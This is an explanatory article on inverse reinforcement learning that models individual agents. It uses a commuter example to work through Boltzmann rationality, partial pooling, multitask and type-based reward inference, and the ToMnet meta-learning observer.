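# Learning the Quirks of One Agent: Agent-Specific Models in Inverse Reinforcement Learning

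## How an observer infers what an agent wants, and where individuals differ

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer what an agent wants from what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal or a program, and the observer is whoever watches and models it. In most of these methods, the observer uses a generic agent model, which means assuming that all agents turn their wants into actions in the same way. In a smaller body of work, the observer instead fits a model to one identified agent and improves that model each time the two meet.

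People use what they know about a friend to explain what that friend does. Jara-Ettinger's *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* (2019) gives the example of arranging to meet a friend for coffee and finding that she isn't there. The friend is scattered, so you first guess that she got distracted on the way or got the date wrong. Then you remember that the coffee shop has a second branch next to her office, and you realize she is probably there, wondering where you are. If a stranger had not turned up, you would have had only general assumptions to go on, such as that people who agree to a meeting usually mean to come.

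In this story, the guess based on where she works is probably better than the guess based on her character. Knowledge of one person can mislead, and Jara-Ettinger argues that an observer has to consider several explanations and weigh each by how well it fits what happened.

Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's mental states theory of mind. Jara-Ettinger proposes that it works roughly like IRL: we have a model of how beliefs and desires produce actions, and we use it in reverse to infer beliefs and desires from actions. Jara-Ettinger concludes that this account is incomplete, because IRL assumes that all agents choose in identical ways, while two people with the same beliefs and desires may still make different, reasonable choices. Real theory of mind also includes "learning agent-specific models of how people think".

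### A walk to work, forwards and backwards

A commuter walks to her office every morning. The main road takes 9 minutes, but it crosses a railway, and one morning in five the barrier is down and she waits another 5 minutes. The river path always takes 12 minutes.

A *state* is her situation at one moment, such as "at home" or "at the lowered barrier". An *action* is something she can do in that state, such as setting off from home by road or by river. Her *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *reward function* gives each state or outcome a number for how much she values it. If the reward is −1 for every minute on the way, she wants only to arrive quickly. A *Markov decision process* consists of the states, the actions, the reward function, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next (the barrier's one in five) and a discount factor, which shrinks later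 rewards. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The discount factor can be 1 here, meaning no shrinkage, because every walk ends.

Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. This is −(9 + 0.2 × 5) = −10 for the road and −12 for the river. The *planner* is the process, possibly a biased or limited one, that turns her rewards and beliefs into actions. With a perfect planner, she takes the road every day.

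Reinforcement learning works in this direction, from reward to policy, and IRL reverses it. The observer has the streets, the barrier and a record of her walks, and looks for the reward function that best explains the walks. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car that has to merge into dense motorway traffic and can learn the speed and safety preferences of "a typical driver" from slip-road recordings. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust (2026) know of, in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also models a typical traveller. Google Maps researchers estimated a route-preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, and the recommendations built on it improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Such a model may be enough for advising travellers in general, but it is less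 clearly enough for predicting what this commuter will do tomorrow.

### Why one record fits many rewards

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. There is always more than one, and they always include the function that is zero everywhere, because if nothing matters to a commuter, taking the same road every day is as good as anything else she could do.

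More plausible alternatives remain once we exclude that one. Doubling all the commuter's rewards doesn't change which route is best. A bonus of 5 points for stepping onto the river path doesn't change it either, if she loses the same 5 points on leaving. Arora and Doshi also list adding a constant among the changes that leave the optimal policy alone, but *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route choice, adds the condition that the length of the episode must be fixed or otherwise controlled. Without that condition, adding 2 to the commuter's reward for every minute raises the value of a minute of walking from −1 to +1, so the longer route becomes the better one.

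The true reward is *identifiable* if enough behaviour of the available kind would single it out. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that there can be several reasons for doing the same thing. They also distinguish using IRL to have a robot copy a skill, where a wrong reward is acceptable if it produces the right movements, from using it to learn what a person wants, where the reward itself must be right.

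### The usual model of choice

Real commuters do not take the best route every day, and a model that allows no mistakes breaks at the first one. The standard repair is *Boltzmann rationality*, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × Q):

P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / sum over all available actions a′ of exp(β × Q(s, a′))

P(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The exponential turns any value, including a negative one, into a positive weight, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly differences in value affect the choice. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always picking the best action. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023) interpret β as the degree of rationality the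 observer attributes to the agent.

For the commuter, the road is better than the river by 2. At β = 1, the odds that she takes the road are exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, so she takes it on 88 per cent of mornings. At β = 0.1, the odds fall to exp(0.2), or about 1.2 to 1, and she takes the road on 55 per cent of mornings.

These frequencies reveal more about the commuter's reward than a perfect chooser's decisions would. An all-zero reward now implies a 50 per cent split, which an 88 per cent record rules out. But the formula depends only on the product of β and Q, so a commuter who minds each minute twice as much and chooses half as carefully would produce the same frequencies. An observer who assumes the same β for everyone will therefore misjudge individuals, mistaking a careless commuter for one who minds each minute less.

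The randomness can be interpreted in different ways. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports the justification that the formula assumes as little as possible beyond certain constraints implied by the observed behaviour. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes another justification, in which the agent starts out indifferent and can put only limited effort into finding out which action is good, with β representing that effort. Rawat and Rust explain that economists reach the same formula by supposing that the agent chooses perfectly but sees things that the observer doesn't. For example, the commuter's choices might look like mistakes only because the observer doesn't know that she can see the barrier from her kitchen window.

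### What the model counts as noise

Suppose she takes the river path four mornings in a row. With β = 1 and the reward known, the model gives this a probability of about 1 in 5,000, and then forecasts an 88 per cent chance of the road on the fifth morning, exactly as before. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) uses a similar walker to show that, under this model, past actions carry no information about the next one once we know the state and the reward, because each departure from the best action is independent. But people's departures tend to repeat, whether from bias, muscle memory or limited attention.

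An observer who is free to revise the reward infers from those four mornings that she likes the river. That may be true, but it is the only thing such an observer can infer from them, because the generic model can explain a repeated quirk only as noise or desire.

Laidlaw and Dragan address this by assuming that a person picks a whole policy, with better policies more probable, and then sticks to it. Each action the observer sees narrows down which policy it is. They first tested this on simulated apple pickers who walked around an obstacle, each of whom kept to a usual side between 50 and 100 per cent of the time. The new model predicted the most consistent walkers especially well. It also predicted those who chose a side at random better than Boltzmann rationality did, because it accounted for the fact that even they never turned back halfway.

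They then tested the models on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' actions no better than chance in any of three kitchens. The policy-based model did almost as well as a program trained to copy human players, although it had seen no human play beforehand and had less than three minutes of each person's play to adapt to. However, the researchers had to supply the reward. They could do this because everyone knows the aim in Overcooked is to deliver soup, but an observer usually has to infer the aim too.

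### Four places where individuals differ

An *idiosyncrasy* is a lasting way in which one agent's reward, beliefs or planner differs from the population's. The β in the formula is part of the planner, but it is worth treating separately because it affects how consistently the agent chooses without changing what the agent favours. Here is one quirk of each kind for the commuter, with the values as they enter her choice.

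| Where she differs | The quirk | Road | River | β | Share of mornings by river |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (generic model) | none | −10 | −12 | 1 | 12% |
| Reward | She enjoys the river as much as 3 minutes saved | −10 | −9 | 1 | 73% |
| Beliefs | She thinks the barrier is down four mornings in five | −13 | −12 | 1 | 73% |
| Planner | She knows the odds but plans for the worst morning | −14 | −12 | 1 | 88% |
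| Consistency of choice | She barely compares the routes | −10 | −12 | 0.1 | 45% |

The second and third rows describe a woman who loves the river and a woman who is wrong about the barrier, and on this walk the two will always behave identically. Four river mornings in a row favour either of them over the generic commuter by a factor of about 1,400, but no number of further mornings will favour one over the other. Formal proofs that behaviour alone cannot separate reward from bias go well beyond this example. The difference still matters to anyone who wants to help her, because a woman who is wrong about the barrier would welcome a timetable, while one who loves the river needs nothing.

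A mistake about an agent's beliefs or how she plans can become a mistake about what she wants. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that when a model leaves out relevant states, the learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows formally that the Boltzmann model is robust to many kinds of error about how people choose, but none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Individuals plausibly disagree about how much later rewards count and what leads to what. Skalse and Abate also cite departures from the standard models that psychologists have documented in people generally, such as sensitivity to risk and hyperbolic discounting, where a reward loses value steeply at first as it is delayed and then more slowly. They don't expect any model of human behaviour to be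 free of such errors.

*Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (2026) reverses the usual procedure. It holds the task and its goal fixed and uses individuals' choices and the dynamics of their responses to infer how they differ in action and effort. This avoids confusing wants with quirks, but it assumes that everyone wants the same thing.

### What makes a difference lasting and individual

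An idiosyncrasy is a departure from the average that persists over time and remains after the observer has allowed for the agent's group. If the commuter takes the river once because she was on the phone and missed the turning, that is random error and doesn't help the observer predict next week's route. If she takes it every day of a sunny week in May, she may only be in a good mood. Her four mornings in a row are therefore weaker evidence than four spread over a year would be, because few moods last that long. If everyone on her street has avoided the crossing since an accident there, her address predicts her route as well as her own record does. To decide how far to trust her few mornings against everyone else's habits, the observer can use *partial pooling*, which takes a weighted mix of the two.

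Much research has treated this variation as noise to be averaged out. Govoni, Bartashevich and colleagues (2026) criticise this practice in *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences*, noting that reinforcement-learning models of animal behaviour typically present only the best individual or the population average, although individuals in biological populations differ consistently. They study how such differences arise. One route is the "hot stove effect", in which an agent that has a bad first experience with an option avoids it and so never learns that the option is usually fine. Two commuters could start out identical, but if one of them meets a lowered barrier in her first week, a year later she could be the woman in the third row of the table.

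### Ways of meeting an agent again

"Repeated interaction" covers several arrangements, and the observer learns different things from each. Watching a person take the same walk on more mornings only gives a better estimate of how often they make each choice. The observer learns more about what the person wants by watching them somewhere new. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows how observing an agent act on the same reward in sufficiently different environments reduces the ambiguity about that reward, for agents whose choices follow a softened rule like Boltzmann's.

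An observer can also learn from an agent's corrections. Suppose a navigation program proposes the road, but the commuter turns towards the river instead. Her correction reveals an error in the program's model of her, so it is more informative than another morning that went as predicted.

An observer who can choose what to test can do better still. Suppose the observer puts up a sign outside the agent's house on a day when the barrier is sure to stay up, saying that the road will take 9 minutes. If she believes it, she will take the river half the time if she is the river lover, but only 5 per cent of the time if she is the woman with the wrong belief or the one who plans for the worst. The observer can tell those last two apart with a different sign that gives the true odds of one in five. This corrects the false belief, so the woman who held it returns to taking the river 12 per cent of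 the time, while the cautious planner, who already knew the odds, stays at 88 per cent.

In the last arrangement, the observer and agent act together, so the observer's actions become part of the agent's situation. Laidlaw and Dragan trained programs to cook alongside a simulated human partner in Overcooked. Programs built on their policy-based model did better than those built on Boltzmann rationality. Giving a program a memory of its partner's earlier actions in the game made little difference, which surprised Laidlaw and Dragan, who suspect that programs with memory may simply be hard to train.

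## Weighing one agent's record against what is known of others

Suppose the commuter will walk some extra minutes to pass a favourite café that is not on her shortest route. If her reward is −1 for every minute of walking, the most extra minutes she will accept equals her reward for passing the café. An observer needs to know that reward to predict her walks in a new part of town.

Across all commuters the number averages 5 minutes with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds fall between 4 and 6. Each morning the observer gets one reading of her number, say from the detours she accepts and refuses in a navigation program. The readings are noisy, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, because rain or an early meeting changes what she will accept that day. Her readings average 8, so her own record predicts 8 for her, while the generic model predicts 5.

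### How much her own record should count

Partial pooling puts a weight w, between 0 and 1, on her record and the rest on the population mean:

estimate = w × (her average) + (1 − w) × 5

Her average is off because of noise. One reading has a noise variance of 3² = 9, and averaging n independent readings cuts this to 9/n. The population mean is off by however much she differs from other commuters, which has a variance of 1² = 1. The noise has nothing to do with how unusual she is, so the expected squared error of the estimate is simply

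w² × 9/n + (1 − w)²

Raising w increases the first term and shrinks the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative is zero, which gives w × 9/n = 1 − w, and therefore

w = n/(n + 9)

The 9 here is the noise variance divided by the population variance. If commuters differed from one another with a standard deviation of 3 minutes instead of 1, the ratio would be 1, and a single reading would get half the weight.

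With this w, the pooled estimate has an error of 9/(n + 9). An estimate from her record alone has an error of 9/n, and the generic model has an error of 1 however long the observer watches.

| Readings | Weight on her record | Pooled estimate (minutes) | Error, generic model | Error, own record alone | Error, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
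| 81 | 0.9 | 7.7 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.1 |

An estimate based only on the commuter's own record would need 9 readings to become as accurate as one based only on data about other people. From the first morning, a pooled estimate that uses both is more accurate than either alone.

These errors are averages over all commuters, and pooling can make the estimates worse for unusual ones. For anyone whose true number lies within 1.4 minutes of the mean, which is 84 per cent of commuters, pooling has a lower expected error than using the person's own record alone, however many readings there are. For a commuter whose true number is 8, pooling lowers the expected error with one reading but raises it with two or more. The observer cannot tell at the start which kind of commuter a given person is.

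### Applying her model to a stranger

Suppose the observer uses the model fitted to the first commuter to predict the detours of a new commuter, someone they have never seen act. Machine-learning researchers call the new commuter a held-out agent.

Her fitted estimate differs from 5 by w times the difference between her average and 5. Such averages vary across commuters with a variance of 1 + 9/n, which equals 1/w, so the estimate has a variance of w² × 1/w = w. The stranger's own difference from the mean adds 1. The expected squared error is therefore 1 + w, or 1.1 after one reading, 1.5 after 9 and 1.9 after 81. It rises towards 2, twice the generic model's error, because two random commuters differ even when one is modelled perfectly. This commuter is far from the mean, so using her model to predict 7.7 minutes for strangers gives a much larger expected squared error of 2.7² + 1, or about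 8.3.

The observer can avoid the loss by storing the population's mean and spread separately from this commuter's deviation of +2.7 minutes. For a stranger, the observer leaves out the deviation and starts at 5, with the generic model's error of 1.

### Many people briefly or a few people often

So far the observer has known the population mean, but in practice someone has to estimate it, and that takes observations too. Suppose the observer can take 810 readings in total, with n from each of 810/n commuters. Each commuter's average varies around the population mean with a variance of 1 + 9/n, so the mean of those averages has a variance of (1 + 9/n) divided by 810/n, which is (n + 9)/810.

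| Commuters watched | Readings of each | Variance of the estimated mean | Error for a stranger | Error for a commuter in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 810 | 1 | 0.012 | 1.01 | 0.91 |
| 90 | 9 | 0.022 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 81 | 0.111 | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 810 | 1.011 | 2.01 | 0.01 |

The observer's error for strangers is lowest when it watches many people briefly, but watching a few people often works better for predicting those same people. Going from 810 commuters to 90 raises the error for strangers by only about 1 per cent and nearly halves it for those in the data. The error for strangers rises substantially only when the observer watches a handful of people.

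Another reason to avoid single readings is that the weight depends on the ratio of noise to population variance, and one reading per person shows only the sum of the two, which is 10. To find out how much of that is noise, the observer has to take more than one reading from at least some people.

### From one number to a reward function

A reward function usually has many entries, and the observer must infer them from actions. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) built the same two levels into IRL in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*. They had already suggested in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) that such a model would suit a population of agents. "Multitask" covers both one person doing several tasks and several people doing the same task with different preferences, since in both cases each demonstration has its own reward function.

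The observer in this method doesn't know the population prior, so it starts with a prior over possible population priors, called a hyperprior. Each demonstration then updates the observer's estimates of both the agent that gave it and the population.

In one of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's two versions, the reward-policy prior, each agent draws a reward function from one population distribution and an inverse temperature β from another, and acts by the Boltzmann formula. The observer therefore pools information across agents about both what they want and how consistently they choose. Each reward function divides a total of 1 among the states, so the observer can't explain the same behavior by doubling every reward and halving β. This removes part of the ambiguity between what an agent wants and how consistently it chooses.

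To fit this version, a program makes many random guesses about the population. From each guess, it draws a reward function and a β for every agent and calculates how probable that agent's recorded actions would be under them. It then weights the guess by the product of these probabilities. A guess that fits 19 agents well but the twentieth badly gets almost no weight, so the program can waste most of its guesses.

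Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf find it awkward to commit to any one formula for how an agent chooses. In their policy-optimality prior, the observer states only a belief about how good the agent is, giving for every ε the probability that the agent's policy falls short of the best one by less than ε. The program first works out which policies fit the agent's record. For each of those policies and each candidate reward function, it then computes the shortfall, which is the most value the policy gives up from any state. Reward functions gain probability if they make the agent look about as competent as the observer expected.

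Experiments on simulated agents tested both versions. One set used a row of states with different rewards and compared the reward-policy version with an imitator, a program that copies recorded actions without inferring any reward. The total stayed at 10 demonstrations, divided among 1, 2, 5 or 10 tasks. The reward-policy version's advantage over the imitator grew with the number of tasks. On a single task with longer demonstrations, the policy-optimality version consistently outperformed the imitator, while the reward-policy version with random guessing converged slowly.

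The experiment closest to the café used randomly generated decision problems, with one demonstration of 50 steps for each task. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf compared the two-level model with a flat one that assumed a single reward function behind all the demonstrations. With 20 tasks, the flat model found better policies than the demonstrators' own, and the two-level model did clearly better still. As they added tasks, the two-level model's advantage grew and the flat model slowly got worse. However, they drew the agents' rewards from the same kind of two-level distribution that the model assumes, and the agents chose by the Boltzmann formula, so the result shows that pooling works when its assumptions hold.

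The method is also expensive. Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, call its inference intractable even for toy-sized problems.

Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to pool agents' records with less computation. They fit reward weights to each agent's record, with a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance between those weights and the average over all agents. This amounts to a bell-shaped population prior. In the café example, it would put a weight of n/(n + 9λ) on the commuter's record, so λ = 1 gives the earlier formula and a larger λ moves her estimate closer to 5.

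Their test was a 9 × 9 grid containing gold, silver, lava and other ground. One simulated agent liked silver, another liked gold and a third liked both. The observer had 1,000 trajectories (records of single runs) from two of the agents and between 1 and 100 from the remaining one. With pooling, the observer learned near-optimal behaviour for the remaining agent after two of that agent's trajectories in all five repetitions. When it used only that agent's trajectories, it needed 50 or more even in the best repetition.

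A generic model, which merges every agent's records into one, worked for the agent that liked both metals, because collecting either metal suits that agent well. For the gold-lover and the silver-lover, the merged model never reached a positive total reward. Pooling also failed for these two when the observer had no trajectories from them, so the observer got most of what it needed from one or two of the agent's own runs.

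The strength of the penalty, λ, mattered most when there were few trajectories. Results then varied widely between repetitions at both λ = 0.01 and λ = 1. Gleave and Habryka suspect that at λ = 1 the estimate depended too much on what the other agents happened to do. The middle value, 0.1, did best. After 20 trajectories, all the settings were near-optimal. Researchers have since trained neural networks to learn such priors from many agents, which avoids having to choose a formula for the penalty.

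### When people come in types

The weight n/(n + 9) was derived from means and variances alone, so it is the best fixed weighting for a population of any shape. If the population and the noise are both bell-shaped, no other kind of estimate has a lower expected squared error. For other populations, a different kind of estimate may do better. This commuter is a reason to suspect that, because under the bell curve only about 1 commuter in 450 would average 8 minutes or more over 81 readings.

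Suppose instead that there are two types of commuter. Nine in ten will walk an extra 4 minutes and 40 seconds for a café, and the rest are café lovers, who will walk an extra 8 minutes. The mean is still 5 minutes and the standard deviation is still 1. One reading of 8 raises the probability that she is a café lover from 10 to 17 per cent, for an estimate of 5.2 minutes, almost the same as before. After nine readings averaging 8, the probability is 97 per cent and the estimate is 7.9, compared with 6.5 from the pooling formula. The observer learns faster because there are only two values to decide between.

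An observer usually has to discover the types as well. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, do this by expectation-maximisation. Starting from provisional reward functions for the types, their program computes the probability that each trajectory came from each type. It then refits each type's reward function, weighting each trajectory by its probability of coming from that type, and repeats both steps. When a new trajectory arrives, the program computes its type probabilities and plans with the average of the types' reward functions, weighted by those probabilities.

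The test used a simulated highway, where one person drove in four styles. In one style, the driver avoided collisions but didn't mind going off the road. On a new stretch of driving in that style, the typed model did better than a model learned from that stretch alone, and better than one learned from all the driving merged into one record. The styles were sharply distinct by design, because the driver acted them out on request.

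Babeş-Vroman and colleagues have to fix the maximum number of types in advance. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, let the number grow with the data. After M trajectories, the next one has a prior probability of α/(M + α) of belonging to a new type. The existing types share the remaining probability in proportion to how many trajectories each has so far. With α = 1 and 12 trajectories, the chance of a new type is 1 in 13. The observer can therefore assign an unfamiliar agent to a new type instead of forcing it into a known one.

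Pooling a person's data with the wrong people's can be much worse than not pooling at all, as Choi and Kim's highway experiment shows. They used three simulated drivers with three short trajectories each, and measured the value lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. Their method lost about 0.35, and fitting every trajectory separately lost 0.52. Expectation-maximisation got stuck on wrong groupings, and lost 0.89 when allowed up to six types and 4.53 when allowed up to three, which was the correct number. The methods ranked in the same order on a new trajectory from one of the drivers.

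People may also differ by degrees along a few shared dimensions. A commuter might weigh speed, cost and crowding in her own proportions without belonging to any type. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) build each agent's choice probabilities from a few patterns shared by all agents, weighted separately for each agent. They then convert the patterns into rewards and recombine them using the agent's weights. This lets them estimate a commuter's reward for a district she has never walked through, as long as other commuters have been there and differ enough among themselves to reveal every shared dimension.

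The choice of people to observe therefore matters, as well as their number. To test this, Tran and colleagues deleted observations from the agents that were most informative about one dimension at certain states. The error grew mainly along that dimension, and it grew more than when they deleted the same number of observations without targeting that dimension.

They also varied the data from 100 to 10,000 decisions per agent in three simulated settings: navigation, driving and a recommender system. At every amount, their method was best at recovering an agent's rewards in places where only other agents had been. Separate fits came close only in driving with 10,000 decisions, and naive merging was poor throughout. In the recommender setting, with 128 agents and 500 decisions each, the correlation with the true rewards was 0.78 for shared patterns, 0.35 for four types and 0.18 for separate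 fits. In driving, the four types did as well as the shared patterns, at 0.88. All the agents were synthetic, with four hidden preference dimensions built in. Whether real people's preferences are that simple is still an open question.

Most methods for learning multiple reward functions are restricted to discrete states, but real data tend to be messier than that. According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), researchers who used expectation-maximisation to sort students into subtypes from records of their behaviour had to describe each situation with 17 discrete features.

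### When one person wants different things

The café formula treats the commuter's number as fixed and each morning's noise as independent. Suppose that her taste for the café also varies with her mood, with a standard deviation of 1 minute, and that each mood lasts a week. All the readings from one week then share a mood, so averaging them doesn't remove its effect. The best weight becomes 1/(2 + 9/n), which stays below one half however many readings the observer takes that week. With 81 readings, the weight is 0.47 instead of 0.9.

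People can also switch abruptly between techniques. Arora and colleagues watched workers on an onion-sorting line alternate between picking up onions to inspect them and rolling them quickly to see more of the surface. One reward function can't explain both techniques, and an average of two would describe neither. Arora and colleagues therefore group trajectories by technique, regardless of who produced them, and penalise unnecessary groups. They simulated both techniques with a robot arm. Their program found two reward functions in most runs and only one in a few. With the rolling technique, the demonstrating robot binned 8 of 12 blemished onions, compared with 6 for behaviour based on the learned reward.

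An agent may even switch reward functions halfway through a trajectory. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* gives the example of a driver who is taking the highway to lunch and changes route when an electronic toll comes into effect. In such cases, the observer learns several reward functions together with the driver's transitions between them. If tastes drift slowly, the observer can give older observations less weight.

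### When the observer doesn't know who is acting

Partial pooling also assumes that the observer knows whose readings are in each record. If the commuter shares her phone with a husband whose number is 5, and half the readings are his, the average attributed to her is 6.5. More readings make the observer more confident in that average, which is wrong for both of them.

An observer can group behaviour by type without knowing who produced it. Choi and Kim collected three runs of a Mario video game from each of four players: an expert, a coin collector, an enemy killer and one who just ran for the finish. They didn't tell their program who had played which run or how many players there were. It formed five groups, put one of the coin collector's runs in with the expert's, and split the enemy killer's runs between two groups. But these four players had very different styles. Two coin collectors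 with the same tastes would have landed in one group, leaving the observer with a good model of coin collectors but no way to learn how the two differed.

An observer who wants a model of each individual can infer who is acting along with what they prefer. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) models how infants form expectations about the agents they watch. Each agent has its own preferences among objects and its own efficiency, both drawn from a prior. The model treats the agent's identity on each trial as a random variable, and the goal depends on that agent's preferences. If the model were applied to the shared phone, a 10-minute detour would be partly evidence about what the commuter likes and partly evidence that she, not her husband, was carrying the phone.

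## A network that learns about agents in general and then about one agent

In the café example, someone had to decide in advance how commuters differ, whether they vary along a bell curve or fall into types. That gets harder when agents also differ in how far they see, what they remember and which way they turn at a wall. A neural network can instead learn from examples what agents have in common and what to look for in a new one.

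In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained an observer of this kind, called ToMnet. In each round of training, ToMnet receives records of one agent's past episodes, each a single run through a small simulated world, and predicts what that agent will do in another world. The agent usually changes from one round to the next. ToMnet never receives an agent's name, reward function or policy, so it improves mainly by learning to infer what an agent is like from a short record. Machine-learning researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. The records in a round always come from one agent, so the shared-phone problem doesn't arise.

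### Three networks and a short list of numbers

ToMnet consists of three networks, which the researchers train together.

The character net turns each past episode into a short list of numbers, then adds the lists position by position to get the *agent embedding*. For example, if the commuter's first walk gives (0.4, −0.1) and her second gives (0.5, 0.1), her embedding is (0.9, 0). Nobody decides beforehand what each number stands for. Training adjusts the character net until the numbers are useful for prediction, so agents that behave alike tend to get similar embeddings. Researchers have also used embeddings to model individual chess players.

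The mental state net takes the embedding and the current episode so far as input. Its output represents temporary facts about the agent, such as which objects it has already walked past. The prediction net combines this output and the embedding with the current state of the world. It gives a probability for each possible next action, a probability that the agent will end up taking each object, and a map of where the agent is likely to be from now on, weighted toward the near future.

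The weights of ToMnet's three networks don't change when it is applied to a new agent. They contain what ToMnet has learned about agents in general, so they act as the population prior, and the embedding is the agent-specific part. ToMnet can model a new agent quickly because it only has to process the agent's record once, whereas most IRL methods search for a reward function that fits the record.

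### How much one move to the left reveals

The simplest agents in the experiments have no goals. Each has its own fixed probabilities of moving up, down, left or right or staying where it is at every step. These probabilities come from a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard way of drawing random numbers that add up to 1. Its parameter α controls how lopsided they are. At α = 0.01, almost every agent has one action that it nearly always takes, and that action varies from agent to agent. At α = 3, most agents mix all five. Rabinowitz and colleagues call a population of agents drawn with the same α a species.

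If an observer knows α and has seen n moves, k of them to the left, the best prediction is

P(next move is left) = (α + k) / (5α + n)

Before the first move, the predicted probability of a move to the left is 1/5 in either species. After one move to the left, it rises to 1.01/1.05, or about 0.96, in the first species (α = 0.01) and to 4/16, or 0.25, in the second (α = 3). The formula is partial pooling again, with a weight of n/(n + 5α) on the agent's own record of n moves, so a single move gets a weight of 95 per cent in the first species and 6 per cent in the second.

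| Moves seen, all to the left | α = 0.01 | α = 3 | Half the agents from each species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The researchers trained a separate ToMnet for each species on 1,000 agents, with 0 to 10 observed moves per agent. ToMnet's predictions came close to the formula's, even though it did not have the formula. Rabinowitz and colleagues consider this unsurprising given earlier theoretical work on neural networks. It is still a useful check, because for most other agents there is no exact answer to compare against.

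They also tested each ToMnet on species it had not trained on, after a single observed move. Each predicted a new species less well than a ToMnet trained on that species. By the formula, an observer trained on single-minded agents gives each of the other four actions a probability of about 0.01 after seeing a mixed agent go left. The true probability of each, given that one move, is about 0.19.

Such mistakes are usually measured by the *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to what actually happened. An observer that gives every action a probability of 20 per cent has a loss of 1.61. The observer with the wrong prior has an average loss of 3.50, so it does worse than if it had learned nothing about agents. The opposite mistake is less serious. An observer trained on mixed agents has an average loss of 1.40 on single-minded ones, which is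 much worse than the 0.21 it could have achieved but slightly better than guessing.

Training on both species at once avoids this. ToMnet then learned that there were two kinds of agent and adjusted its predictions accordingly. The last column of the table gives the ideal predictions for an even mixture. The first move is equally likely to be to the left in either species, so it doesn't help tell them apart, and the prediction lies halfway between those for the two species. The second move is more informative. If it is also to the left, the probability of a third left move rises to 0.84. If it is upwards, the probability of left falls to 0.25, because an agent that makes two different moves in a row is almost certainly a mixed one. The predictions depend on more than the agent's species, since each agent within a species also has its own probabilities.

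### Agents with a favourite object

The next agents each pursue goals in an 11 × 11 grid with random walls and four coloured objects. Taking an object earns a reward and ends the episode. A typical agent gets a reward of nearly 1 for its favourite object and almost nothing for the other three. The penalty is 0.01 for each move and 0.05 for bumping into a wall. These agents all plan perfectly, so only their rewards differ, as in standard IRL.

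In one experiment, ToMnet received between 0 and 10 snapshots of an agent, each showing a single move in a different past world. Its predictions improved with more snapshots, but they were better than chance even with none, because any of these agents will, for example, leave a corner or take the only object within reach. ToMnet could also combine this general knowledge with what it had learned about a particular agent. When the snapshots suggested that an agent preferred the pink object, ToMnet still predicted that the agent would take the blue one if shut in with it, because wandering around would only add to the agent's penalty for moving.

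In another experiment, one agent in five had a penalty of 0.5 per move instead of 0.01. For such an agent, two extra steps cancel the advantage of its favourite object, so it usually takes the nearest object. ToMnet had to infer whether a choice reflected the agent's preferences or its movement penalty.

A long detour shows that an agent has a low movement penalty, because an agent with a high penalty wouldn't make one. A short walk is ambiguous. Agents with a low penalty make up 80 per cent of the population, and about a quarter of them happen to have their favourite nearest, which is about 20 per cent of all agents. Agents with a high penalty make up another 20 per cent, so after one short walk the odds are about even.

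ToMnet received between 0 and 5 full past episodes, and one was enough for it to tell these cases apart. After seeing an agent detour to the orange object, it predicted that the agent would go for orange again from anywhere in a new world. When another agent had taken the shortest path to a green object, ToMnet mostly predicted that the agent would take a nearby object.

### Predicting neural networks it had never met

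The most varied agents were neural networks that the researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. An agent earned the full reward only if it reached a marked square before taking its favourite object. One of the three species was blind and sensed only its own last action and reward, but had a memory. The second saw a window of 5 × 5 squares but had no memory, and the third had both sight and memory.

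ToMnet trained on 120 of these agents and then had to predict the behavior of 120 held-out ones. The agents were less varied than these numbers suggest, because each set came from only 30 separately trained networks. The researchers made four agents from each network by rearranging which object it perceived as which. They also kept only the best 20 of every 33 networks they trained, so neither set included an agent that had learned the task very badly. The held-out agents came from new networks, but the researchers had trained those networks with the same procedure as the others.

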